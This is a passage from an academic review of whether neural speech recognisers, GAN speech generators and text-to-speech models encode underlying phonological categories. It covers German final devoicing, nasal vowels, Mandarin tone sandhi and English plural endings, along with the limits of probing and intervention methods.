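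Alignment search did much worse. The researchers tried to give each position its own subspace so that they could, for example, copy the vowel of *crisp* into *plant*. These swaps produced the right real word only 10.2% of the time and never produced the right invented word. The state contained the phoneme and the decoder used it, but the phoneme was not encoded in a separate subspace for each position, as the swap assumed.

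### Flipping an underlying feature

Momeni and colleagues edited phonemes that appear in the output. An underlying feature of a neutralised sound should not appear there, so a test should check that flipping the feature changes behaviour that depends on the underlying category and leaves the neutralised sound itself unchanged.

Imagine a German model that hears a singular and can either repeat it or produce its plural. A researcher plays *Rat* and flips the voicing of its final consonant in the hidden states that both tasks use. There are at least four possible results:

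| Repetition | Plural | What the edit probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| [raːt] | *Räde* | Underlying voicing |
| [raːd] | *Räde* | Audible voicing |
| [raːt] | *Räder* | The word, from *Rat* to *Rad* |
| [raːt] | *Räte* | Nothing that the plural depends on |

The plural alone cannot distinguish the first result from the second, in which the model has treated the consonant as an audible [d], nor can the repetition alone distinguish it from the last, because an edit with no effect also leaves [raːt] unchanged. Even with both, a researcher who looked only at the plural's consonant could not rule out a change of word. The plural's ending should differ between these cases, because a model that changed only the voicing should keep the *-e* of *Räte*, while a model that switched words should produce the *-er* of *Räder*.

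The direction should come from words in which the contrast is neutralised. The transfer-probe example describes each consonant by two numbers, V (audible voicing) and U (underlying voicing). In plurals, /d/ is (2, 1) and /t/ is (−2, −1), so their difference is (4, 2). Adding this to the final consonant of *Rat*, which is (−2, −1), gives (2, 1), an audible [d]. At the end of singulars, /d/ is (−2, 1) and /t/ is still (−2, −1), so the difference is (0, 2). Adding that to the same consonant changes only the underlying voicing, giving (−2, 1).

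A direction computed from singulars may also contain information about those particular words, so the edit should be tested on different words. The repetition should count as unchanged if the edit alters it no more than real recordings of *Rat* and *Rad* differ. Germans lengthen the vowel slightly in words like *Rad*, and a model trained on their speech might do the same after the edit.

### Can a flexible edit prove anything?

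A researcher with enough freedom in how to edit hidden states can find an edit that confirms almost any hypothesis. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm by some transformation of its hidden states. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on a language task with randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that if nothing limits the transformation, every network implements every algorithm.

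The proof does not apply if the edit has to be linear, but *Parasite Features* shows that linear edits can mislead too. Sutter and colleagues trained a linear edit that used the gender of a sentence's subject to control whether a language model preferred a singular or a plural verb, even though gender does not determine verb number in English.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Let the hidden state be (*g*, *n*), where *g* is −1 for *man* and 1 for *woman*, and nothing later in the network uses *g*. The model outputs *are* if *n* is above zero and *is* otherwise. Both words are singular, with *n* = −0.5, so their states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Suppose we replace only the component of the *man* state along the diagonal, *u* = (1, 1)/√2, with that of the *woman* state. The difference between the two states is (2, 0), and its component along *u* is (1, 1). The state for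 *man* becomes (0, 0.5), and the model outputs *are*. The swap has turned an unused difference in gender into a change in *n*, which controls the verb. In a German recogniser, a trace of vowel length could correspond to *g*, and the preference for the letter *d* over *t* could correspond to *n*.

The usual reply is to restrict the edit and specify it in advance. For *Rad* and *Rat*, researchers would choose the layer, frames, formula and size of the edit before looking at its effect. They would also compute the direction from one set of words and test it on others. This makes a chance link between unrelated directions less likely, though not impossible.

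Most of the success in the phoneme-editing study did not depend on the flexibility that training adds. When Momeni and colleagues took the phoneme vectors directly from averages of the network's states, 62% of edits to invented words succeeded, compared with 72% when they trained the vectors for editing. Learning a separate φ for each position, instead of using one formula for all positions, added only about 4 more percentage points.

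Restrictions also have a drawback, because a network may represent a feature in a form that the permitted edit cannot reach, as the failed swaps in the same study show. A successful restricted edit is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one.

Sutter and colleagues also suggest mapping how the network's output varies across the plane that contains the edit. If the network uses the feature, unedited states already lie in the region that produces their category's output. In the misleading cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

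A German study could add a hypothesis that should fail, such as "words beginning with [r] have a plural with [d]". If the same procedure finds an edit that makes the model follow this false rule, its success with underlying voicing is only weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

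## Latent variables in models that generate speech

To flip a feature in a recogniser, a researcher has to find it in the hidden states, and editing it may also change something else. Generators are easier to experiment on because the researcher can directly set their input, a list of numbers called latent variables. The model produces the sound from these variables, so they can also encode a distinction that the sound loses.

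### From random numbers to a waveform

Most of this research uses generative adversarial networks, in which a generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real recordings. The generator starts from 100 latent variables, each a random number between −1 and 1. Its first layer turns them into a coarse grid of numbers, and convolutional layers expand the grid into 16,384 values, or about one second of audio. The generator never receives a recording and learns only from the second network's scores.

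This training does not assign a meaning to any variable. To find out what the variables do, researchers generate a few thousand outputs, label each for a property such as the presence of [s], and fit a regression that predicts the label from the variables. They then set the most predictive variable to a chosen value, keep the other 99 fixed, and listen to the output. In a recogniser, the only input they could set this way is the recording, and changing it would also change the acoustic evidence.

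### Aspiration after [s]

The linguist Gašper Beguš began this line of work in *Generative Adversarial Phonology*. He trained a generator on 5,463 short clips from TIMIT. Of these, 4,930 contained a /p/, /t/ or /k/ at the start of a word and the vowel after it, as in *pit*. The other 533 had an [s] before the stop, as in *spit*, where English speakers do not aspirate the stop.

The generator learned this difference imperfectly. In the recordings, aspiration lasted 2.34 times as long without [s] as after it, a difference of 32 milliseconds. In the generated clips, it lasted 1.59 times as long, a difference of 23 milliseconds. These figures imply that the average after [s] rose from about 24 milliseconds to 38, while the average without [s] rose only from about 57 to 61. In 19 of 156 generated clips with [s], the aspiration was longer than in any recording with [s]. Children learning English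 also sometimes make the aspiration after [s] too long.

To find the variables that control [s], Beguš labelled 3,800 outputs, 7% of which contained [s], and singled out seven variables. When he set all seven to whichever end of their training range favoured [s], 73 of 100 outputs had an [s] or something like it. Variable 11 alone had a larger effect when set far outside that range, producing [s] in 87 of 100 outputs at −15 and in 96 at −25. Such extreme values help show what a variable does, but they are weaker evidence about how the generator normally produces [s] because it never received them in training.

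He also moved each of the seven variables from −4.5 to 4.5 in small steps. With six of them, the [s] became quieter relative to the vowel and finally disappeared, while the seventh mainly changed the spectrum of the noise. As the [s] disappeared, aspiration appeared on the stop. Sometimes the hiss of the [s] gradually turned into aspiration. Beguš stopped measuring each series once the [s] had gone, so he has no figures for how often the aspiration came back or how long it lasted.

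The generator learned a conditioned surface pattern, in which the length of one audible noise depends on the presence of another. This is still an achievement, since a silent closure separates the two, but it is not evidence of an underlying /p/ returning to its usual pronunciation. Beguš left /b/, /d/ and /g/ out of the training data, so a stop without [s] could only be voiceless, and most of those were aspirated. The data therefore contained no contrast that disappears after [s] and that the generator could recover. Adding words like *beak* would give the generator a choice of stops, although phonologists would still disagree about which one *speak* should have when its [s] is removed.

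### Nasal vowels in English and French

A better comparison uses one feature whose status differs between two languages. English vowels become nasal before a nasal consonant, as in *ban*. In French, nasality can distinguish words by itself, as in *pote* 'buddy' and *ponte* 'clutch of eggs'. In *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, Chen and Elsner (2023) trained one generator on each language, using clips of a vowel and the following consonant. They labelled the outputs with an automatic nasality detector and set the variables most predictive of nasality to values between −5 and 5.

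They then retrained both generators on balanced data, with equal numbers of each type of syllable:

| Training data | Control of nasal consonants | Control of nasal vowels |
|---|---|---|
| English | Two variables, one of them dominant | None of their own; nasal vowels appear with nasal consonants |
| French | Two variables | Two other variables, acting together |
| English, balanced | Two variables, acting together | Two variables, one of which also controls nasal consonants |
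| French, balanced | Some variables affect only consonants | No variables affect only vowels |

With the original data, the latent variables therefore differ as a phonologist would expect. The English generator produces vowel nasality together with the nasal consonant, while the French generator can produce it separately.

The balanced data complicate this account, because the separate control of nasal vowels disappeared after balancing even though nasality still distinguishes French vowels. Only 47 of the 4,686 clips in the original French data had a nasal vowel before a nasal consonant, compared with a quarter of the clips in the balanced set. The balanced English generator also began to produce a few nasal vowels before stops, although its training data contained none. How often sounds occur together seems to matter at least as much as whether they contrast, and Chen and Elsner conclude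 that both may affect the representation.

The English result also depends on a weak measurement. TIMIT does not label nasal vowels, so the researchers trained one detector on vowels and another on nasal consonants, and counted a nasal vowel where both responded. This method could easily confuse a nasal vowel with the start of a nasal consonant. The researchers also report only one generator for each dataset, and training again from different random weights might assign features to variables differently.

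Even a perfect replication would concern only audible nasality. A generator that has to produce both *pote* and *ponte* needs a way to nasalise the vowel without a nasal consonant, whether or not it has anything like an underlying form.

### Words in one layer, sound patterns in the next

A generator trained on whole words might store each word as a block of sound. Two studies from 2025 tested this by examining the layer between the latent variables and the convolutions. In the usual design, this layer produces a grid of 1,024 channels by 16 time steps. Each latent variable has its own grid of weights, which the layer multiplies by the variable's value before adding the grids together.

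Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, trained a generator on 5,803 recordings of nine English words, with one code variable for each word. When they fed the weights of a single code variable directly into the convolutions, the generator produced the corresponding word. A single time step from those weights could produce a vowel. They extracted twelve vowels this way and compared the weights. High vowels had similar weights in different words, and so did low vowels, with the last vowel of *carry* as the main exception. The generator had evidently reused parts across words, though nothing in its training required this.

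The weights for a vowel also contain information about the neighbouring sound, as the hidden states of listening models do, so the parts did not correspond exactly to phonemes. When the researchers placed three copies of the vowel step from *suit* side by side, the output began with an [s]. The same happened with the second vowel of *greasy*, which also follows an [s], and with every mixture of the two.

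Šegedin (2025), in *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, bypassed the word layer. He trained some generators on six words in which [s] never comes directly before a vowel, such as *scope* and *whisky*, and others on a set that included *bossy* and *sap*. He then fed random grids into the convolutions. Generators with 1,024 channels produced almost no recognisable speech, but those with 8 channels produced strings of speech-like sounds.

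In the normal outputs, the gap between [s] and the next vowel was about 21 milliseconds longer when the training words had no [s] before a vowel. With the word layer bypassed, the estimated difference was about 13 milliseconds. The two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), and Šegedin concludes that the convolutions hold the pattern independently of the words. The convolutions clearly hold some of it, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the word layer could contribute too.

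This division resembles the one phonologists propose between stored words and sound rules. A generator trained on German could, in principle, keep a /d/ for *Rad* in the word layer and devoice it in the convolutions. A test could compare the weights for the last consonant of *Rad* with those for the [d] of *Räder* and the [t] of *Rat*. If the weights for *Rad* were closer to those for *Räder*, even though the consonant sounded more like the one in *Rat*, the generator would have something much more like an underlying consonant than anything in the studies so far.

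### Mandarin third tone in synthetic speech

Text-to-speech systems receive categories that are lost in their output. When a Mandarin third tone changes to a second tone before another third tone, pinyin, the standard romanisation, still marks it as tone 3. For *Probing the phonetic and phonological knowledge of tones in Mandarin TTS models*, Jian Zhu trained Tacotron 2, a network that converts text into spectrograms, on 12 hours of speech from one woman. The pinyin input didn't mark where tones change, so the network had to learn the rule from the recordings.

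Five linguists who speak Mandarin natively then listened for errors in new words and phrases made up entirely of third-tone syllables. They found few errors in two-syllable words but many in three-syllable ones, where the correct tones depend on how the syllables group. 'Mickey Mouse', *mi* plus *laoshu*, should have tones 3-2-3, while 'Mongolian', *menggu* plus *yu*, should have 2-2-3. In phrases of 4 to 19 syllables, Tacotron 2 made 1.31 errors on average. Adding vectors from BERT, which contain some information about sentence structure, reduced this to 0.92.

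In the long phrases, the network's mistakes were mostly tone changes at the wrong boundary rather than failures to change a tone. It had apparently learned that third tones change before other third tones, but often could not tell which syllables belonged together. A similar error occurs in Shanghainese, where a word's tones change as a unit. *Improving TTS for Shanghainese* (2023) tested synthetic voices on 23 such units, and the only failure came from VoiceOver, which split a five-syllable word in two.

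These results are evidence that a network can learn a rule and apply it to new words, but much weaker evidence that it learned the category to which the rule applies. Suppose that Tacotron 2 pronounces a tone 3 syllable as tone 2 before another tone 3, and goes back to tone 3 when the researcher replaces the second syllable with one in a different tone. The network could do this without keeping an underlying tone, because the input contained the symbol "3" both times. It only had to learn two pronunciations for that symbol and when to use each.

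In some systems, a hand-written rule may change the tone before the speech network receives its input, so a voice can get the tone change right without the network having learned the rule. *A unified sequence-to-sequence front-end model for Mandarin text-to-speech synthesis* (2019) explains that earlier methods for converting characters to pronunciations needed extra rules to correct the tones afterwards.

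Using Chinese characters as input would make the test harder, because they do not mark tone and the network would have to learn from the recordings which characters have tone 3. Characters that occur in training only before another third tone would serve as a control. If the change of tone is complete, the recordings cannot show whether such a character has tone 2 or tone 3, and the network should have no basis for choosing between them in other contexts. *Form and meaning co-determine the realization of tone in Taiwan Mandarin* cites earlier reports that Beijing Mandarin, unlike Taiwan Mandarin, keeps a small difference between tone 2 and a changed tone 3, and a network trained on Beijing speakers could learn the category from that difference.

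Researchers have begun to study the internal workings of recent systems, which are much more capable than Tacotron 2. One such system, CosyVoice3, uses a language model to turn text into a sequence of speech units. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) decomposed that model's hidden states into thousands of features, some of which correspond to phonemes. Increasing one feature raised the measured probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79, and other features changed the speaker's apparent gender or rate of speech. The study did not test a phonological contrast, but the same tools could show whether a changed tone 3 activates the features of tone 2, tone 3 or both as the model produces the syllable. A language model trained on text may also have learned dictionary tones from that text, so even character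 input might not remove the category completely.

### Restoring a lost contrast

In a survival test, a researcher removes the condition that neutralises a contrast and checks whether the right sound returns. Adversarial generators suit this test because their input does not include a category label.

Beguš's *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations* (2021) reports the closest existing basis for such a test, an experiment with 270 recordings of invented words. Some words began with a voiced stop that became voiceless after a prefix, as in [bulɔ] and [ɔpʰulɔ]. Others had a voiceless stop throughout, as in [pʰɔmɔ] and [ɔpʰɔmɔ]. The prefix therefore neutralised the voicing contrast. The generator learned this well, producing a voiced consonant after the prefix in only 3 of 168 relevant outputs. A single latent variable, number 16, controlled the prefix.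 When it was set to −4.5, all 100 outputs had the prefix, and at 4.5 only one did.

Beguš used this variable to study vowel harmony. The prefix had the vowel [ɛ] or [ɔ], depending on the next vowel in the word. He switched the prefix on, gradually changed the next vowel with another variable, and found that the prefix vowel usually changed to match. He did not report whether [b] returns when the prefix goes away. The test would have four steps:

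1. Generate prefixed words and keep those that match words from the training data, such as [ɔpʰulɔ] and [ɔpʰɔmɔ].
2. Change variable 16 to remove the prefix, leaving the other 99 variables as they are.
3. Record whether each word now begins with a voiced or a voiceless stop.
4. Compare the results for words whose unprefixed form has a voiced stop in training with the results for the others.

The comparison in the last step is essential. If a voiced stop appears in 70% of the first group and 65% of the second, the generator is mostly producing voiced stops regardless of the word. If the figures are 70% and 10%, the latent variables preserve the difference. Starting from [bulɔ], adding the prefix and removing it again would prove nothing, because the generator always gives the same output for the same input.

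If removing the prefix from [ɔpʰulɔ] did not restore the [b], the result would be hard to interpret. The generator received the recordings in random order, with nothing to indicate that [bulɔ] and [ɔpʰulɔ] were forms of one word, so removing the prefix might produce a different word. If the [b] did return, it could be because the training data contain [bulɔ] but not [pʰulɔ], and a generator that tends to produce words from its training data would restore the [b] without keeping any record of voicing.

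In Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, the vowel [ʊ] becomes [u] before a later [i] or [u], so /gʊl/ 'to mix' gives [guli] 'I mix', with the same [u] that other words have underlyingly. Barman, Mahanta and Sharma (2024), in *Deciphering Assamese Vowel Harmony with Featural InfoWaveGAN*, trained a generator on 4,789 recordings of 82 Assamese words. It produced new words that followed the harmony pattern, such as [debeku], along with errors like [pɔdobi] for [podobi], where only the nearest vowel had changed. Barman and colleagues did not test whether the vowel goes back to [ʊ] when the ending of a generated [guli] is removed.

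To rule out a preference for familiar words, the training data could include both [bulɔ] and an otherwise identical [pʰulɔ], each with the prefixed form [ɔpʰulɔ]. The researcher would then find a second variable that controls voicing in unprefixed words and set it independently of the prefix:

| | Second variable set to voiced | Second variable set to voiceless |
|---|---|---|
| Without prefix | [bulɔ] | [pʰulɔ] |
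| With prefix | [ɔpʰulɔ] | [ɔpʰulɔ] |

If the generator produced this pattern, and measurements found no trace of voicing in the prefixed forms, the second variable would encode a distinction that is inaudible after the prefix but audible without it. But the variable might control voicing only in unprefixed words and have no role in prefixed ones, where the generator has learned that stops are always voiceless. Telling these possibilities apart requires a language in which the lost voicing still changes another sound in the prefixed word.

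## English plural endings: an underlying /z/ or a pattern over surface sounds

A network can treat several surface sounds alike without storing the single sound from which phonologists derive them. The English plural ending, for example, is [z] in *dogs*, [s] in *cats* and [ɪz] in *dishes*. The third-person verb ending varies in the same way, as in *runs*, *jumps* and *finishes*. Phonologists usually derive all of these from one /z/, which becomes [ɪz] after sibilants (hissing sounds such as [s] and [ʃ]) and [s] after other voiceless sounds.

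MIT OpenCourseWare's *Phonetics, shading into Phonology* gives reasons for choosing /z/ over /s/ as the underlying plural ending. Deriving [z] from /s/ would take a rule that voices /s/ after voiced sounds, but *place*, *lance* and *purse* show that English has no such general rule. Deriving [s] from /z/ fits a general pattern, since no English words end in sequences like [pz]. The analysis also implies a neutralisation, because *laps* and *lapse* sound the same even though *laps* ends in underlying /z/ and *lapse* in /s/.

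Hyman (2018), in *Why underlying representations?*, points out that instead of assuming an underlying /z/, one could list the three plural endings and the sounds each one follows. He considers this workable, though less appealing for rules that are fully general and apply across words.

### Analogies between words

Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, tested how wav2vec 2.0 represents these endings. They used the smaller version, trained without transcripts, and added a "word probe" to each layer. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one does not choose between labels. It multiplies each hidden state by a learned matrix, which reduces it from 768 numbers to a vector *z* of 32. Training moves frames of the same word together and frames of different words apart, using the penalty

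L = max(0, *m* + D(*z*, *z*⁺) − D(*z*, *z*⁻))

D is the cosine distance between two vectors, *z*⁺ comes from another recording of the same word, and *z*⁻ comes from a different word. The penalty is zero once *z* is closer to *z*⁺ than to *z*⁻ by at least the margin *m*.

The researchers averaged the frames of each word into one vector and tested analogies between words, much as Choi and colleagues did between phones. For example:

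*shirts* − *shirt* + *cheese* ≈ *cheeses*

They sorted all 334,008 recorded words by their distance from the calculated vector and noted the rank of *cheeses*, where 0 is the best rank. When they replaced *shirt* and *shirts* with a random pair of words, the average rank was 94,306.

The test words were 753 nouns and 52 verbs with unambiguous inflected forms. Gauthier and colleagues left out *stacks*, which can be a noun or a verb, and *patients*, which sounds like *patience*. They asked whether the word probe distinguishes four things:

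| Distinction | Example |
|---|---|
| Plural or verb ending | *daughter* : *daughters* :: *own* : *owns* |
| [z], [s] or [ɪz] | *daughter* : *daughters* :: *lip* : *lips* |
| Real or false inflection | *daughter* : *daughters* :: *beside* : *besides* |
| Ending that fits the preceding sound or one that does not | *lip* : *lips* :: *bay* : *bays* or *base* |

If an analogy works despite a mismatch, the difference between the two vectors does not depend much on that distinction.

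### Across endings, word classes and false inflections

Both wav2vec 2.0 and the word probe beat the random pairs at every layer. These are the average ranks at layer 8, where the researchers ran their detailed comparisons:

| Analogy | wav2vec 2.0 | Word probe |
|---|---|---|
| Between real plurals | 6.7 | 1 |
| Between real verb forms | 37 | 7.9 |
| Between false plurals | 76 | 8.4 |
| Between false verb forms | 66 | 8.7 |

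Crossing between nouns and verbs worsened the rank by an average of 34.7 places in wav2vec 2.0 but only 7.1 in the word probe. Whether both word pairs had the same ending sound also mattered much less in the word probe. In wav2vec 2.0, *exist* and *exists* predicted *lip* and *lips*, which also have [s], better than *daughter* and *daughters*. In a regression for the word probe, having [s] in both pairs improved the rank by an estimated 0.08.

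To estimate the best result an analogy could achieve, the researchers also used some recordings of *shirt* and *shirts* to predict other recordings of *shirts*. In the word probe, this gave average ranks of 1.9 for nouns and 0.1 for verbs. Noun analogies between different words were therefore as good as analogies within one word, while verb analogies between different words were clearly worse. A common mistake was to choose another form of the right verb, such as *pleasing* for *pleases*.

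Averaging over whole words could have favoured the word probe, because its training makes all the frames of a word similar. Gauthier and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with single sounds, adding the difference between the [s] and the [t] of *shirts* to the last sound of *cheese*, and got similar results.

The insensitivity to endings thus comes mainly from the word probe, not from wav2vec 2.0 itself. The information this linear probe keeps was already accessible in the hidden states, but the word labels determined what it discarded. It could discard the voicing of the ending after *lip* and still identify the word, because English has no separate word [lɪpz]. After a vowel, voicing does distinguish words, as in *bays* and *base*.

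### *Bays* or *base*

The fourth experiment tested whether the word probe still encodes voicing where it distinguishes one word from another. Gauthier and colleagues found 35 sets of three words like *bay*, *bays* and *base*. *Bays* fits the rule for plural endings because its [z] follows a voiced sound, while *base* has [s] in the same position. They added the difference between a real pair, such as *lip* and *lips*, to *bay* and checked whether the result was closer to *bays* or *base*. With the word probe, the result for most sets was closer to the word that fits the rule every time, even though *lips* itself ends in [s].

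Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the word probe tracks a "distributional regularity". In their view, it represents a final sibilant that fits the sound before it, whether or not the sibilant is a suffix. They suggest that recognising words may not require separate representations of sounds and of meaningful word parts.

The evidence that the ending has to fit comes almost entirely from these 35 sets. In the other experiments, an analogy could reach *lips* without getting the voicing right, because there was no [lɪpz] to compete with it. In all 35 sets, the word that fits ends in [z] and the other ends in [s]. A balanced design is impossible because it would require words like [lɪpz], which English lacks. Gauthier and colleagues reply that the vectors cannot simply mean "add [z]", because they predict plurals in [s] and [ɪz] about as well. That is a good reply to the simplest version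 of the objection, but the vectors could still favour [z] wherever both sounds are possible.

A stored plural suffix would also favour *bays*, the plural of *bay*. In most of the 35 sets, the preferred word is an inflected, possessive or contracted form of the first word. Only a handful, such as *may*, *maze* and *mace* or *rye*, *rise* and *rice*, avoid this problem. Reporting them separately would show whether the preference remains without a real inflection.

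### Vowel length and the missing baseline

English vowels are longer before voiced consonants, so *bays* has a longer vowel than *base*. The vectors might therefore encode a change in vowel length rather than a final sibilant. Gauthier and colleagues reply that, if so, vectors from plurals in [z] should predict plurals in [s] less well than vectors from other plurals in [s] do, because the vowel is not lengthened before [s]. They found that both sets of vectors predicted plurals in [s] about equally well.

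This shows that the vectors do not mainly encode lengthening, but vowel length could still affect the choice between *bays* and *base*. *Bay* also has a long vowel, because no consonant follows it, so it may be closer to *bays* than to *base* before the researchers add anything.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found a similar problem in vectors learned from text. Choosing the singular's nearest neighbour, without adding the plural difference, gave the right plural 70% of the time. Subtracting the difference instead still gave the right plural 45% of the time. He recommends always reporting the score without the added difference.

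Gauthier and colleagues' random pairs do not provide this baseline. Two unrelated words probably differ much more than *shirt* and *shirts* do, and adding that larger difference to *cheese* could move the result far from *cheeses*. The random pairs' rank of 94,306 is therefore easy to beat. A fairer comparison is the rank of *cheeses* among the neighbours of *cheese* and, for the 35 sets, how often *bays* is already closer to *bay* than *base* is.

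### What would distinguish a stored /z/

*Differentiable Generative Phonology* (2021) describes an underlying form as a hidden variable that helps explain the different surface forms of one morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word). A distributional regularity relates surface sounds only to each other, so a network can learn that final sibilants tend to be voiceless after [p] and voiced after [g] without deriving the [s] of *lips* from an underlying /z/.

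A shared underlying /z/ would explain success across the three endings, but success does not require one. Archangeli and Pulleyblank (2022), in *Emergent phonology*, argue that speakers can store a set of related surface forms, such as [z], [s] and [əz], and choose among them by context. Phonologists usually posit a single underlying form when the surface forms are phonologically related, the pattern is productive, and the context determines which form appears. According to Archangeli and Pulleyblank, a stored set can have all three properties. The vectors could also carry over from *lips* to *dogs* just because [s] and [z] are similar sounds.

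False inflections are more informative. If the vectors represented a suffix /-z/, they should not apply to *though* and *those*, because *those* has no such suffix. But a shared /z/ need not be a suffix. It could be an underlying consonant that occurs in *those* as well as in *dogs*. The possibilities make different predictions about which pairs should have the same difference vector as *lip* and *lips*:

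| Pair | Suffix /-z/ | Underlying consonant /z/ | Sibilant that fits the preceding sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bay*, *bays* | Same | Same | Same |
| *bay*, *base* | Different | Different | Different |
| *though*, *those* | Different | Same | Same |
| *sick*, *six* | Different | Different | Same |

The crucial pair is *sick* and *six*. The [s] of *six* never alternates with [z], and phonologists normally give such a sound an underlying form identical to its surface form. Zwicky's *The Strategy of Generative Phonology* lists this principle among the field's working assumptions. *Six* therefore ends in underlying /s/ and *lips* in underlying /z/, although both have [s] after a voiceless stop. If the difference between *sick* and *six* turned *bay* into *bays*, that would favour a pattern over surface sounds, whereas *base* would favour underlying consonants.

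Gauthier and colleagues mention *six* as a word that happens to fit the rule, but they average over false inflections without separating words ending in [s] from those ending in [z]. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a suffix-based /z/ than against an underlying consonant. Even the evidence against a suffix is somewhat mixed, because the false inflections include *backward* and *backwards*, which are closely related in meaning. *Though* and *those* are a clearer example of a false inflection.

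Separating *laps* from *lapse*, whose surface forms are identical, would not show that the probe represents an underlying /z/. The probe's training rewards it for separating different words, and word identity can be decoded from wav2vec 2.0, so it could tell the two apart by word identity alone.

### Human listeners and false inflections

People also take longer to judge words that merely sound inflected. In *The processing of English regular inflections*, Post, Marslen-Wilson and colleagues (2008) asked listeners whether two words were the same or different. Listeners answered more slowly for *filled* and *fill* than for *belt* and *bell*. They were also slower for *mild* and *mile*, which are unrelated, and for the invented words *nilled* and *nill*. In all three slower pairs, the final [d] agrees in voicing with the sound before it, as it does in a regular past tense.

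Post and colleagues interpret the delay as an automatic attempt to split the word into a stem and a suffix. If they are right, listeners could respond to *besides* as if it contained a suffix because they have a representation of the suffix. The word probe's success with false inflections is therefore not decisive evidence against a suffix either.

Another experiment suggests that people distinguish plurals from words that only sound like them. In *The representation of plural inflectional affixes in English*, Goodwin Davies and Embick (2019) had listeners decide whether each item they heard was a word. Listeners recognised *trees* about 25 milliseconds faster after *crimes* than after *cleanse*, although both of those words end in [z] after a voiced consonant. This does not show that *cats* and *trees* share an underlying /z/, because the advantage could come from the shared plural meaning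 and all the plurals ended in [z]. Goodwin Davies and Embick propose comparing pairs like *cats* and *trees* in future work.

Brain recordings offer limited support for a form shared by the [z] and [s] plural endings. In *Do listeners access abstract morphological representations while processing speech?*, Chang, Jesse and Sanders (2025) recorded 25 people's brain responses to these sounds as plural endings and as parts of nouns like *maze* and *moose*. A model based only on the sounds fitted best overall. A model with an abstract suffix fitted equally well 400–500 milliseconds after the sound began, but only when a number such as *two* had made the plural predictable.

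### New words and other endings

The main results come from recordings that Gauthier and colleagues had also used to train the word probe. They found the same trends in about five hours of held-out recordings, but these contained too little data for the detailed comparisons. Only one suitable plural, *hearts*, occurred at least five times. The researchers did not test invented words.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, ran a stronger test on text models, using the choice between *a* and *an*. They found a direction in the models' word vectors that separated words beginning with a vowel sound from other words. Although they fitted this direction only to words whose spelling matches their sound, like *apple* and *banana*, it correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as *hour* and *university*. They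 then created 500 artificial word vectors and varied only the component along this direction. The models' preference shifted from *a* to *an*, so the models were using the feature for words they could not have memorised. The choice between *a* and *an* depends on how the next word actually sounds, however, so this is still not evidence of an underlying form.

A speech version could use an invented word such as *snay*, with recordings of [sneɪz] and [sneɪs] that have the same vowel at the same length. Neither form is a known word. If the pattern is general, adding the difference between *lip* and *lips* to *snay* should give a vector closer to [sneɪz] than to [sneɪs].

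Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes inflecting a word always means adding the same vector. If wav2vec 2.0 represents endings less regularly, it could look more sensitive to nouns, verbs and particular endings than it is, and the word probe could look less sensitive than it is.

They also tested only English. In a talk ISI announced as *Emergent Morpho-phonological Representations in Models of Spoken Word Recognition* (2026), Breiss reported the same conclusion for words ending in *-er*, but those were also English. Running the *snay* test on a model trained only on another language would show whether the preference for [z] comes from learning English or from the acoustics of the recordings.

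## A test on an opaque interaction: raised vowels before flaps

In Canadian English, *writer* and *rider* have the same flap but different vowels, so the voicing difference lost from the consonant still has an audible effect. This makes them a better case of opacity than *cats* and *dogs*, whose endings take their voicing from the preceding sound. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a pattern on a model trained on audio, so this section proposes one, and its predictions are untested.

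Existing studies cover parts of this test. Martin and colleagues probed neutralised stops in words like *speak*, which involve no opaque interaction. The closest precedent for changing a sound pattern inside a network is *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes?* (Silfverberg, Tyers and colleagues, 2021), which studied text-based networks that inflect Finnish words. Some Finnish consonants change before certain suffixes, as in *katu* 'street' and *kadun* 'of the street'. The networks often encoded 17 such changes in a handful of dimensions, and scaling the activity in those dimensions controlled whether a consonant changed and in which direction. But the spelling *katu* gives the network the original consonant, whereas a speech model given *writer* receives only a flap.

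### The vowel gives the answer away

The main difficulty, as noted earlier, is that a probe at the flap may only be reading a copy of the raised vowel.

Moreton's *Phonological abstractness in English Diphthong Raising* reports measurements showing that voicing affects the offglide, the closing part of the diphthong, as strongly as the start. The usual transcriptions, [ʌɪ] and [aɪ], show a difference only at the start. The effect grows towards the consonant, so some of the best evidence about the lost voicing is in the frames right next to the flap, and a small error in marking the boundary would count them as part of the flap.

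The choice of speakers also matters. *Canadian Raising in Chicagoland* (Hualde, Luchkina and Eager, 2017) reports a smaller vowel difference before flaps than before word-final consonants, and listeners from the area were only moderately good at telling the words in such pairs apart. A network that failed on recordings of such speakers might just have missed a weak cue.

### A rule or a new vowel?

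It is also unclear what a network would have to learn. Mielke, Armstrong and Hume (2003), in *Looking through opacity*, revived Joos's view that the raised diphthong has become a phoneme of its own. On this view, *writing* and *riding* differ in their stored vowels, and the pattern is not opaque. They treat the older, predictable distribution of the two diphthongs as a "historical relic" (quoted in Fullerton 2019). Idsardi points out that this account requires speakers to store *knife* in two forms, /nʌɪf/ and /naɪv/.

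His reply relies partly on new words. Mathematicians talk about the *ith* or *yth* element of a sequence, and Idsardi and the speakers he consulted in southwestern Ontario raise the vowel in both words, although children hardly ever hear them. Some of his referees doubted that other speakers do the same. Even if they do, the *th* is audibly voiceless, so *ith* shows that raising is productive but not that it applies before a flapped *t*. A speaker could store the raised vowel in *writer* and still raise vowels before voiceless sounds in new words. Idsardi's phrases with *lie to me* are better evidence because they contain a flap.

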